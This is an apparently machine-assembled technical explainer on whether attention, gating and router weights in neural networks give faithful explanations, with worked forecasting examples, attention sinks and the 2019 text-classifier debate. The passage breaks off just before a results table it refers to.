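# Faithfulness of interpretations drawn from learned attention and gating weights

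## What are attention and gating weights, and what would make them a faithful explanation?

Many neural networks compute, for each input, numbers that scale how much each piece of information contributes to the output. Attention weights scale positions, such as the words of a sentence or the past days in a sales record, while gating weights, or gates, scale features, signals or whole sub-networks. These numbers are easy to plot, and the plots often resemble what an expert would do, so people commonly read them as the model's reasons. Such a reading is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produces its output.

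Suppose a supermarket chain forecasts tomorrow's sales of bottled water with a network that contains two smaller forecasters. One works from the past week's sales, the other from the same season in earlier years. A gate g, between 0 and 1, blends them:

forecast = g × recent + (1 − g) × seasonal

An analyst plots g over three years and finds that it stays near 0.27 when daily sales are steady and rises to about 0.82 when they swing. The analyst concludes that "the model trusts recent data in turbulent times". This sentence is appealing largely because a human planner might well follow the same rule. But it can mean several things, and the plot supports only the weakest of them.

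### Softmax, attention, gates and routers

Most of these weights come from a function called the softmax, which turns any list of scores into non-negative numbers that sum to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights by dividing their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, by the sum, 11.11, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every score would not change the weights, so a softmax weight depends only on how an item's score compares with the others. The weights must sum to 1 even if none of the items is useful.

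In attention, the network multiplies its inputs by learned matrices to get three kinds of vector: a query for the position that collects information, and a key and a value for each position that supplies it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, write this out for a forecaster. The latest day supplies the query q, and every day i in the window supplies a key kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ:

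aᵢ = softmax(q·k / √d)ᵢ, output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with d, which could otherwise push almost all the weight onto a single day. If three days have weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and value vectors (4, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), the output is about (2.9, 1.4).

The weight aᵢ differs from a regression coefficient. Chen and Wang compare attention with the vector autoregression, the standard linear model for several series at once, in which each lag has fixed coefficients that may be positive or negative. Attention weights are never negative, and the network recomputes them for every window. A day's contribution also depends on its value vector and on how later layers use the sum. A full transformer, the architecture behind most language models, runs several attention heads in parallel in each layer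 and stacks many layers, so anyone looking for a sensible pattern has many sets of weights to search.

The gate in the bottled-water model is a sigmoid gate. The sigmoid function squeezes a single score into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose the network has learned the score z = −2 + 10u, where u is the past week's volatility (the standard deviation of daily sales divided by their mean). In a calm week u is 0.1, so z is −1 and g is 0.27. In a volatile week u is 0.35, so z is 1.5 and g is 0.82. If the recent forecast is 140 cases and the seasonal one is 100, the blend is 111 cases in the calm week and 133 in the volatile week. The values of several sigmoid gates need not add up to a fixed total, so all of them can be near 0 at once. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, use such gates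 throughout their forecasting network so that it can almost entirely skip processing that a given dataset does not need.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer also has a softmax gate over features. At each time step, a small sub-network takes all the input variables together and produces a score for each one. A softmax turns the scores into variable selection weights, and the model multiplies each variable's processed vector by its weight and adds up the results. This is the same arithmetic as attention, with variables in place of positions. If price, temperature and promotions scored 2, 1 and 0, their weights would again be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lim and colleagues offer these weights as a way to identify the variables that matter most for a forecasting problem.

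A router is a gate over sub-networks, called experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced a router that scores every expert, keeps the k highest scores and gives all other experts a weight of exactly zero, so the model need not run them. Four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2 would get weights of 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. Current language models use similar routers. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32. Routers tend to settle on the same few experts, so Shazeer and colleagues added a training penalty for uneven use. This makes it harder to read a router's choices as reasons, because the weights partly reflect the penalty, which is unrelated to the token being processed.

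### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. An interpretation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They also argue that human judgement of an interpretation measures its plausibility and cannot test its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the interpretation.

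People do rely on it in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed a small sample of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

Attention and gating weights seem to have an advantage over explanations that a separate method produces afterwards, because the model actually multiplies by them. Jacovi and Goldberg still treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, and tests on text classifiers had by then called its inherent interpretability into question. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported poor faithfulness in the built-in explanations of existing interpretable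 forecasters, although they were presenting a rival design.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any interpretation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful it is, and for which models and inputs. Nobody has a direct way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, that their conclusions vary across tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem. It therefore helps to state an interpretation's claim precisely before testing it.

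### Four claims in one sentence

"The model trusts recent data in turbulent times" could mean any of the following:

- The pattern claim: g is higher when sales are volatile.
- The effect claim: this rise in g changes the forecasts that this model makes.
- The design claim: networks of this design, trained on data like these, reliably learn to behave this way.
- The world claim: recent sales really are a better guide to tomorrow's sales when demand is volatile.

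The pattern claim is the easiest to check, but it describes only numbers inside the network. Checking it requires a record of g over many days and a measure of volatility that the analyst fixed beforehand; a few striking plots are not enough. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) gives an example in which the weights follow a consistent pattern but do not show when the model expects the peak. The model forecasts the next 24 hours of electricity demand in Panama, and its attention weights run over the weather and calendar data for those hours. Over 31 days, the weights formed a stable daily profile, with a correlation of 0.83 between a single day's profile and the average one. The forecast peak had a median timing error of zero, but the most heavily weighted hour was typically five hours away from the actual peak and never matched it.

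That result does not show that the attention weights have no effect on the forecast. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather data with average values, the profile became almost flat, so the profile does depend on the weather. They did not alter the weights themselves, so we cannot tell from this experiment how the weights affect the forecast.

Testing the effect claim requires that kind of intervention. For the bottled-water model, the analyst would set g to its calm value of 0.27 on the volatile days, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the forecasts. On the day in the calculation above, the forecast would drop from 133 cases to 111. If most forecasts hardly changed, the pattern would be real but have little effect on them. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for irregularly timed series, describes a similar test that sets the three largest attention weights to zero, rescales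 the rest to sum to 1, and measures the change in error on held-out data. Accuracy fell substantially and consistently, which is decent evidence that the heavily weighted variables matter to that model. A claim about when the weights shift would need a further test that blocks the shift. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the general point in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that looking at attention patterns is useful for generating hypotheses, but testing them requires intervention.

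### Measuring importance without the weights

Three other methods estimate how much each input matters to a model without reading its attention weights or gates, so their estimates can be compared with the weights.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. For the bottled-water model, the gradient with respect to yesterday's sales is the sum of two parts. The first is g times the response of the recent forecast, and the second is the response of the gate itself times the difference between the recent and seasonal forecasts. Someone who reads only g will miss the second part. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, which leaves out the attention weights' own response to the input. They conceded that gradients are not a sufficient account of a network either, but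 at least it is clear what a gradient measures.

Deletion removes an input, or replaces it with a neutral value, and measures how much the output changes. Ablation instead removes a component of the network. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods as forms of deletion. They differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine and how they summarise the result. Deletion can also test a ranking of inputs produced by another method. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, masked the inputs of a grocery-sales forecaster from the supposedly most important to the least, and the forecasts changed faster than when the order was random. The effect was clear on average over 30 series but varied a lot between series. A longstanding concern about deletion is that the altered input may be unlike anything the model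 saw in training.

The effect of deleting one feature can depend on which others are present. Suppose a promotion adds 10 cases to the forecast on an ordinary day and 30 in a heatwave. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. On a hot day with a promotion, the promotion can be added before the heat, for an effect of 10 cases, or after it, for an effect of 30, so its SHAP value is 20 cases.

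This requires choosing how to fill in features that have not been added yet. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two options. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features, while the observational version uses their correlations with the known features. In the paper's mortality model, which did not include body mass index, the observational version still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with inputs the model does use.

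### From one model to the design and the world

All of these measurements concern one trained network. The design claim is about what training produces, and training involves chance. The random seed determines the starting values of the parameters, the order of the training data and, in many networks, which units are switched off at each step. Training the same design on the same data with a new seed often barely changes accuracy, but it produces different parameters and may produce different attention or gating weights. Akamatsu and Yamanaka trained their demand model from three seeds. The median timing error of the forecast peak was zero every time, but the most heavily weighted hour missed the actual peak by a median of 4.5, 6 and 1 hours. Someone who had trained only the third model might have concluded that attention comes close to marking the peak.

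Evidence for the design claim must therefore come from several trained models. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes that a feature's importance can differ between models, and describes work that examines importance across all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, distinguish the explanation of one fixed model from the average explanation over many refits, and calculate a confidence interval from the spread between refits. They refit on resampled data, which is a stricter test than changing only the seed because the data vary too.

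A separate risk is testing an interpretation on a period that was not held out. A held-out period is one whose data played no part in training, in choosing the model or in forming the interpretation, and the last two conditions are easy to break. Kechyn sets aside the final 16 days of each sales series but uses them to pick the best point in training, so they helped to choose the model. The bottled-water analyst has already looked at three years of gates, so testing the sentence requires a fourth year. Random days from the same three years would not work, because days from a single volatile week could fall on both sides of the split.

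The claim about the world needs evidence from outside the network. A simple start would be to score the recent and seasonal forecasts separately against actual sales on the volatile days of a held-out period. If the recent forecast is no better on those days, the network has learned a rule that does not help. A related question in econometrics is Granger causality, which is whether the history of one series improves forecasts of another, given everything else that is known. Chen and Wang state that attention weights alone do not test this. The weights describe how one fitted model combined its inputs, whereas a Granger test checks whether the best forecast changes when the series is left out. The test also requires an estimate of how large a difference chance alone would produce. Even a positive result would concern prediction, and would not show what would happen if the chain changed something.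 Kechyn makes the same distinction for sales, writing that a large attribution to promotions means that the model relies on the promotion data, "not that promotions cause sales in the world".

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that research often conflates auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon behind it. The two goals can require different measurements. Chen and colleagues changed loan applicants' features in order of SHAP value and tracked a model's predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster with interventional SHAP values than with observational ones, because the interventional version credits only features the model uses. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. In that test the observational version found more of the 40 genes, because it also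 credited informative genes that the fitted model did not use.

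## Why can a large weight have little effect on the output?

The gate in the bottled-water model blends two forecasts, both measured in cases of water, so a gate of 0.82 means roughly what it appears to mean. But most networks apply their weights to internal signals that have no unit and no fixed size. A large weight on such a signal can have little effect on the output in several ways.

### The weight multiplies something

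Suppose a network multiplies each of two signals by a gate and adds the results. The first signal has size 0.1 and a gate of 0.9, so it contributes 0.09. The second has size 5 and a gate of 0.1, so it contributes 0.5, which is more than five times as much.

The same applies to attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of an attention head at position i as

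yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on it. The function f turns xⱼ into a value vector and then applies the head's output matrix. They measure the norm (length) of the whole term, ‖αᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖, instead of αᵢⱼ alone.

The norm-based measure was tested on BERT, an early transformer language model, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Each passage contained markers separating its two paragraphs. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on these markers, but by the norm-based measure the markers contributed little. The larger the weight on a marker, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Among ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so short vectors offset large weights mostly at special markers and punctuation.

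BERT also discounted common words, which a plot of its attention weights would not have shown. Common words tended to have shorter transformed vectors than rare ones (the rank correlation between rarity and norm was 0.75), but their attention weights were hardly different (the correlation with rarity was 0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also matched words to their translations more accurately from the norms than from the weights.

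The norm of a contribution ignores its direction. Contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have a norm of 3, but they sum to zero. The norm is a better measure than the weight of what goes into the sum, but it doesn't measure the effect on the model's output.

### Gates and signals can trade scale

Ordinary training does not fix the size of an internal signal, so a network can make a gate larger and its signal smaller without changing anything else. Write the output as Σₖ gₖsₖ, with gates that sum to 1. Choose any positive constants cₖ, let Z = Σⱼ cⱼgⱼ, and define

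g′ₖ = cₖgₖ / Z, s′ₖ = sₖZ / cₖ

The new gates still sum to 1, and every product g′ₖs′ₖ equals the old gₖsₖ. In the example above, constants of 1 and 81 give Z = 9. The gates change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, and the signals change from 0.1 and 5 to 0.9 and about 0.56, but the contributions are still 0.09 and 0.5. In a softmax gate, swapping the weights only requires adding about 4.4 (the natural logarithm of 81) to the second score.

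The trade is exact if the gate is constant, because Z is then a fixed number. If the gate depends on the input, Z does too, and each signal network has to multiply its old output by Z. A sufficiently flexible network can do that, but a small linear one generally cannot.

With two signals and fixed constants, the trade multiplies the ratio between the gates by the same number on every input. If the two forecasters inside the bottled-water model were free to output something other than forecasts, the model's gate could range from 0.04 in calm weeks to 0.31 in volatile ones, instead of from 0.27 to 0.82, without changing the final forecasts. The gate would still rise with volatility, but nobody would conclude from these values that the model relied mainly on recent sales.

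Fully flexible signal networks would not preserve even the rise. They could absorb factors that vary with the input, so that both gates stay at 0.5 while the signals become 2gₖsₖ. An almost uniform gate, like the one learned by a model of stock returns, is therefore weak evidence that the signals contribute equally. The algebra shows only which solutions are possible. The one that training reaches depends on the initial parameters and on any penalty on large parameters.

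### Different attention weights can give the same output

Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). With attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the output is

0.1 × (4, 0) + 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 2) = (2, 1)

Weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 also give (2, 1). The second token has by far the largest weight in one pattern and by far the smallest in the other, but later layers receive the same output from both. The outputs match because the second vector is the midpoint of the other two. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, but because the weights must also sum to 1, different weights can give the same output only if the three vectors lie on a line.

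In a long sequence, different sets of attention weights can produce the same output without the coincidence a short sequence would require. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call a head's attention weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely. They proved that with n positions and value vectors of d entries, the weights can move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output or their sum of 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a passage of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions. The weights can move some distance in these directions before any weight becomes negative.

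Brunner and colleagues also subtracted the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. Raw and effective attention were identical in passages of fewer than 64 tokens. In longer passages, the correlation between them fell, and the peak of attention on separators in BERT's middle layers disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring norms. A drawback of effective attention is that its entries can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose entries sum to 1.

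How much this matters for interpretation is debatable. The head computed one set of weights, and an alternative set matters only if the head's queries and keys could have produced it. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that condition to the definition. The equivalence also holds only for the value vectors of one input. If a different second token had the vector (2, 3), the first pattern would give (2, 2.6) and the second (2, 1.2). Non-identifiability is therefore a stronger objection to using the weights to explain a single output than to using them to predict how the output would respond to a change.

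### A position holds more than its own input

Attention weights apply to positions, but people usually read them as applying to the words or days at those positions. After the first layer of a transformer, each position's vector already combines information from several positions.

Take a text of two words, w₁ and w₂. Suppose that after the first layer, position 1 still holds only w₁, while position 2 holds 70% w₁ and 30% w₂. If the second layer puts weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the two positions, its output is

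0.2w₁ + 0.8(0.7w₁ + 0.3w₂) = 0.76w₁ + 0.24w₂

The weights favour position 2, but about three quarters of the output comes from the first word.

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT comes from the token originally at that position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still well above an equal share. The original token was usually the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more in 30% of cases. In a separate test, a simple linear mapping could still identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. The original token can therefore be recovered from a vector even when most of the vector's content comes from other tokens. Labelling an attention plot with words seems reasonable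 for the first layer and becomes less accurate with depth.

Forecasting networks that run a recurrent layer before attention have this problem because each day's vector already also summarises the days before it when it reaches the attention layer.

### Bypasses, cancellation and substitutes

Many networks add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. With a gate, this residual connection looks like

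h = x + g × F(x)

In a layer with a residual connection, the output can be h = x + g · F(x), where g is a learned gate. If x is 10 and F(x) is 0.5, raising g from 0 to 0.9 moves h only from 10 to 10.45. The residual connection passes x through whatever the value of g, so a gate near zero does not mean that the network ignores x.

Later layers can also cancel what earlier ones added. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced this in several language models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Llama 2 7B has 64 alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. The fourth block adds extreme values, often thousands of times the normal size, to a few entries of certain tokens' vectors, and the 62nd adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The extreme values affect the blocks in between, but measuring only the fourth block would overestimate how much of its output reaches the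 end of the model.

Cancellation can happen within a layer too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied the direct connections between tokens, internal features and predictions in a one-layer transformer. These connections are products of the model's parameters, not attention or gating weights, but their effects add up in the same way. The largest connection from the word fragment "IN" to a next fragment favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its effect on the predictions was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from "IN", because other paths reliably outweighed it. One feature received large inputs about a token's position by two routes, and these almost cancelled. When one rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99.

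A large weight can have little effect on the output when the inputs are correlated. Suppose a sales model takes a weighted average of the readings from two nearby weather stations, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On a day when both report 30°C, the average is 30. It would also be 30 if an analyst reversed the weights, or deleted the first station and gave all the weight to the second. The weights affect the average only when the readings differ, for example because one thermometer breaks.

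### Attention sinks

The best-known example of a large weight with little effect on the output is the attention sink, a position, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention from many other positions almost regardless of the text's content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large language model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention falls on the text's opening marker, which is the same for every prompt.

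Sinks arise largely because softmax weights must sum to 1. Many heads are useful only in particular contexts, and softmax gives them no direct way to output nothing the rest of the time. They can come close by putting their weight on a position with a very short value vector. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and on the opening marker otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker had the shortest.

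*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the weight on a sink then works as a gate. If the sink has weight a₀ and a value vector close to zero, the head's output is approximately

(1 − a₀) × Σⱼ ãⱼvⱼ

where the ãⱼ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. A sink weight of 0.8 therefore shrinks the head's output to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. "This head is mostly switched off here" would be an accurate reading of that weight, while "the model focuses on the first token" would not.

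However, the sink's value vector is not exactly zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that it is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, across five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. If the sink has a weight of 0.8 and the other value vectors have length 1, a sink vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.2. A sink vector of length 1/3 contributes 0.27, which is still the largest term. The sink's share of the output is smaller than its weight suggests in both cases, but it is close to negligible only when the vector is ten times shorter.

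Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force a softmax model to form a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, put nearly all its weight on the opening marker at every non-trigger position. This is because weight on ordinary tokens would produce a zero output only if their value vectors were close to zero, and then the model could not output their average at the trigger. For models with several layers, he proved a weaker result, that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some position. If the weights do not have to sum to 1, a model can solve the same task with no weight on the marker. *When Attention Sink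 Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports a matching result in language models with a billion parameters, where replacing softmax with sigmoid weights that need not sum to 1 cut its measure of sinks from 45.11% to 2.46%.

Barbero and colleagues argue that repeated attention tends to blur the positions together in deep models and long texts, and that sinks slow this by switching heads off. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the opening marker. So the weight on a sink can matter a great deal to the model even though the sink supplies almost nothing.

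The first token seems to take this role because of its position. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first attends only to itself, and the early attention blocks transform it in the same way whatever follows. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven models. In each model, more than 98% of the items developed the extreme values described above. The model's normalisation step then turns tokens with these values into nearly identical vectors, which gives the heads a fixed target. However, the extreme values are not essential, since some changes to the normalisation almost removed them while the sinks remained.

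If a sink acts as a makeshift gate, adding a real gate should make it unnecessary. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding sigmoid gates to a 15-billion-parameter language model and training each version from scratch. Unless the table indicates otherwise, the gate multiplies the output of attention, and its value depends on the token collecting information.

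| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Separate values for each entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors, before attention combines them | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| Same values for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Restricted to the range 0.5 to 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

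The sink almost disappeared only when the gate could switch off each head separately and almost completely for the current token. This fits the explanation well. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues similarly found that gates removed the sinks when they depended on the token's current internal vector, but not when they depended only on its position or identity. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that gating consistently removes sinks across several architectures, but that how it does so during training is still poorly understood. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence stops at texts of 128,000 tokens, and that the models now in use handle longer texts and are built differently.

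Even without the sink, attention weights can still mislead when read on their own. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), they still sum to 1 after the gate acts on the head's output. If a head gives a word a weight of 0.6 and the head's output gate is 0.05, the word's value vector is multiplied by 0.03 in the output. The model now turns the head off through the gate instead of the attention weights, so an analyst has to multiply each weight by the gate value.

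A large weight on a sink can still affect the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention plot of a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image. The first kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image. The second kind had value vectors of ordinary length and sent the same update to many positions, and setting these vectors to zero changed the representation substantially. Adding output gates reduced the first kind from 0.25 per image to none, but raised the second from 0.09 to 3.80. The length of the value vector gives a first indication of which kind a sink is, and replacing the vector is a more direct test.

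### When a weight does equal a contribution

In Kobayashi and colleagues' equation, if all the transformed vectors f(xⱼ) had the same length, the size of each term would be proportional to its weight, and the weights would correctly rank the terms in the sum. For the weights to describe the model's output as well, the sum must be the final step, with no other path around it. Each vector must also depend only on its own input, since otherwise its weight applies to a mixture of inputs.

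The signals must also share a common scale, or the model can again offset a smaller gate with a larger signal. A designer could rescale every signal to the same length, or train each sub-network to forecast the target on its own. Standardising each signal over the whole dataset is a weaker safeguard because it equalises their size only on average. On a given day one signal may still be ten times the other, so it is safer to report the product gₖsₖ than the gate. The product's sign also shows whether an input raises or lowers the output, which attention weights and sigmoid gates cannot show.

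The bottled-water model nearly meets these conditions, provided that its two parts are forecasts in cases. On the volatile day, the recent forecast is 140 cases and its gate is 0.82, so it supplies about 115 of the 133 cases in the blend. That is 86%, close to the gate value of 82%.

Even then, the effect of changing the gate depends on how far apart the two forecasts are, so it can't be determined from a forecast's contribution alone. On a day when both forecasts are 120 cases, a gate of 0.82 gives the recent forecast a contribution of about 98 cases, but the blend is 120 at any gate value.

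## What did tests on text classifiers show about attention weights?

Text classifiers gave researchers a simple setting in which to test attention weights. A typical classifier from the late 2010s has a single attention layer just before the output. First, an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words one at a time and keeps a running memory, processes the text in both directions and produces a vector hᵢ for each word. The attention layer then assigns each vector a weight αᵢ, and a final linear layer turns the sum Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ into a prediction. People coloured the words by weight and presented the result as an explanation of the prediction. Three papers from 2019 tested this practice, with mostly compatible measurements but conflicting interpretations.

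### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They trained classifiers on seven datasets of film reviews, news, online posts, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, as well as models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

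The first test compared rankings of the words in each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The average τ between attention and the leave-one-out ranking was about 0.30. For classifying posts as about baseball or hockey, τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

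Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. The average τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the LSTM's mixing of words across positions.

For the second test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative review, the largest weight was on the word "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also used an optimiser to search for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but keep the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon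 divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence between the adversarial and original weights was close to this maximum.

The main exception was the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. A few words in these records are almost enough to establish the diagnosis, and moving attention weight away from those words changed the prediction a lot.

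### How many weights must go before the decision changes?

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, so any mixing by the encoder would not count against attention. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews. Some applied attention only to words, and others to words and then to sentences. In each test, they set some of the final attention layer's weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and recomputed the prediction.

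Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the predicted probabilities more than removing a random item. But the two effects were often nearly equal, even when the items' weights differed by 0.4. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted class in about 84 to 90% of texts. These models typically weigh ten or fewer sentences, so one might expect removing the top sentence to change the class more often. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often repeated, and that several sentences of a question about sport, for example, may each be enough to identify the topic.

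They then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed. If the weights rank importance well, this should take few removals. They also removed items in random order and in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but usually more than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

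The gradient has an advantage in this test because it measures how the decision responds to changes in the weights, which are what the test changes. It also has a sign, so it can rank items that count against the decision last. The stronger evidence against reading the weights as reasons is that, in word-level models with recurrent encoders, the class often changed only after a large share of the words had been removed, long after the heavily weighted ones. When Serrano and Smith trained models without an encoder, decisions changed much sooner, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better.

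### The reply: four tests of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that the search for adversarial weights had so much freedom that its success was unsurprising. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could choose 179 new weights and had to keep only one number, the probability that the review is positive, almost fixed.

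A trained model, by contrast, computes the weights for every review with the same attention parameters, which it learns together with the rest of the network. There may be no setting of those parameters that produces such prediction-preserving weights across all reviews, and even if there is, training might never reach it. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under their model's own attention layer. The search therefore shows that one trained output layer gives the same prediction with other weights on one text, but not that another trained model would use those weights.

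Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers for the two-class tasks. In the first, they trained a new model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. If it does as well as the original, the task does not need learned attention. They scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

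The second test set a baseline for how much attention varies by chance, by comparing the weights of eight models that differed only in their random seeds. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable. On records of patients without diabetes, they varied a lot between seeds, so the very different adversarial weights for these records are less impressive. Even so, if a new seed can change which words a heatmap highlights, those words do not show how models of this design recognise that a patient has no diabetes.

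In the third test, they took the LSTM's attention weights for each text and froze them inside a simpler network that processes every word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test was a fairer adversary, a whole model trained to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention. For each text, the adversary a minimises

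TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where b is the original model. TVD is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, KL is a measure of how much their attention weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. The table gives the F1 scores from the first and third tests, including a version of the third that used the adversary's weights.

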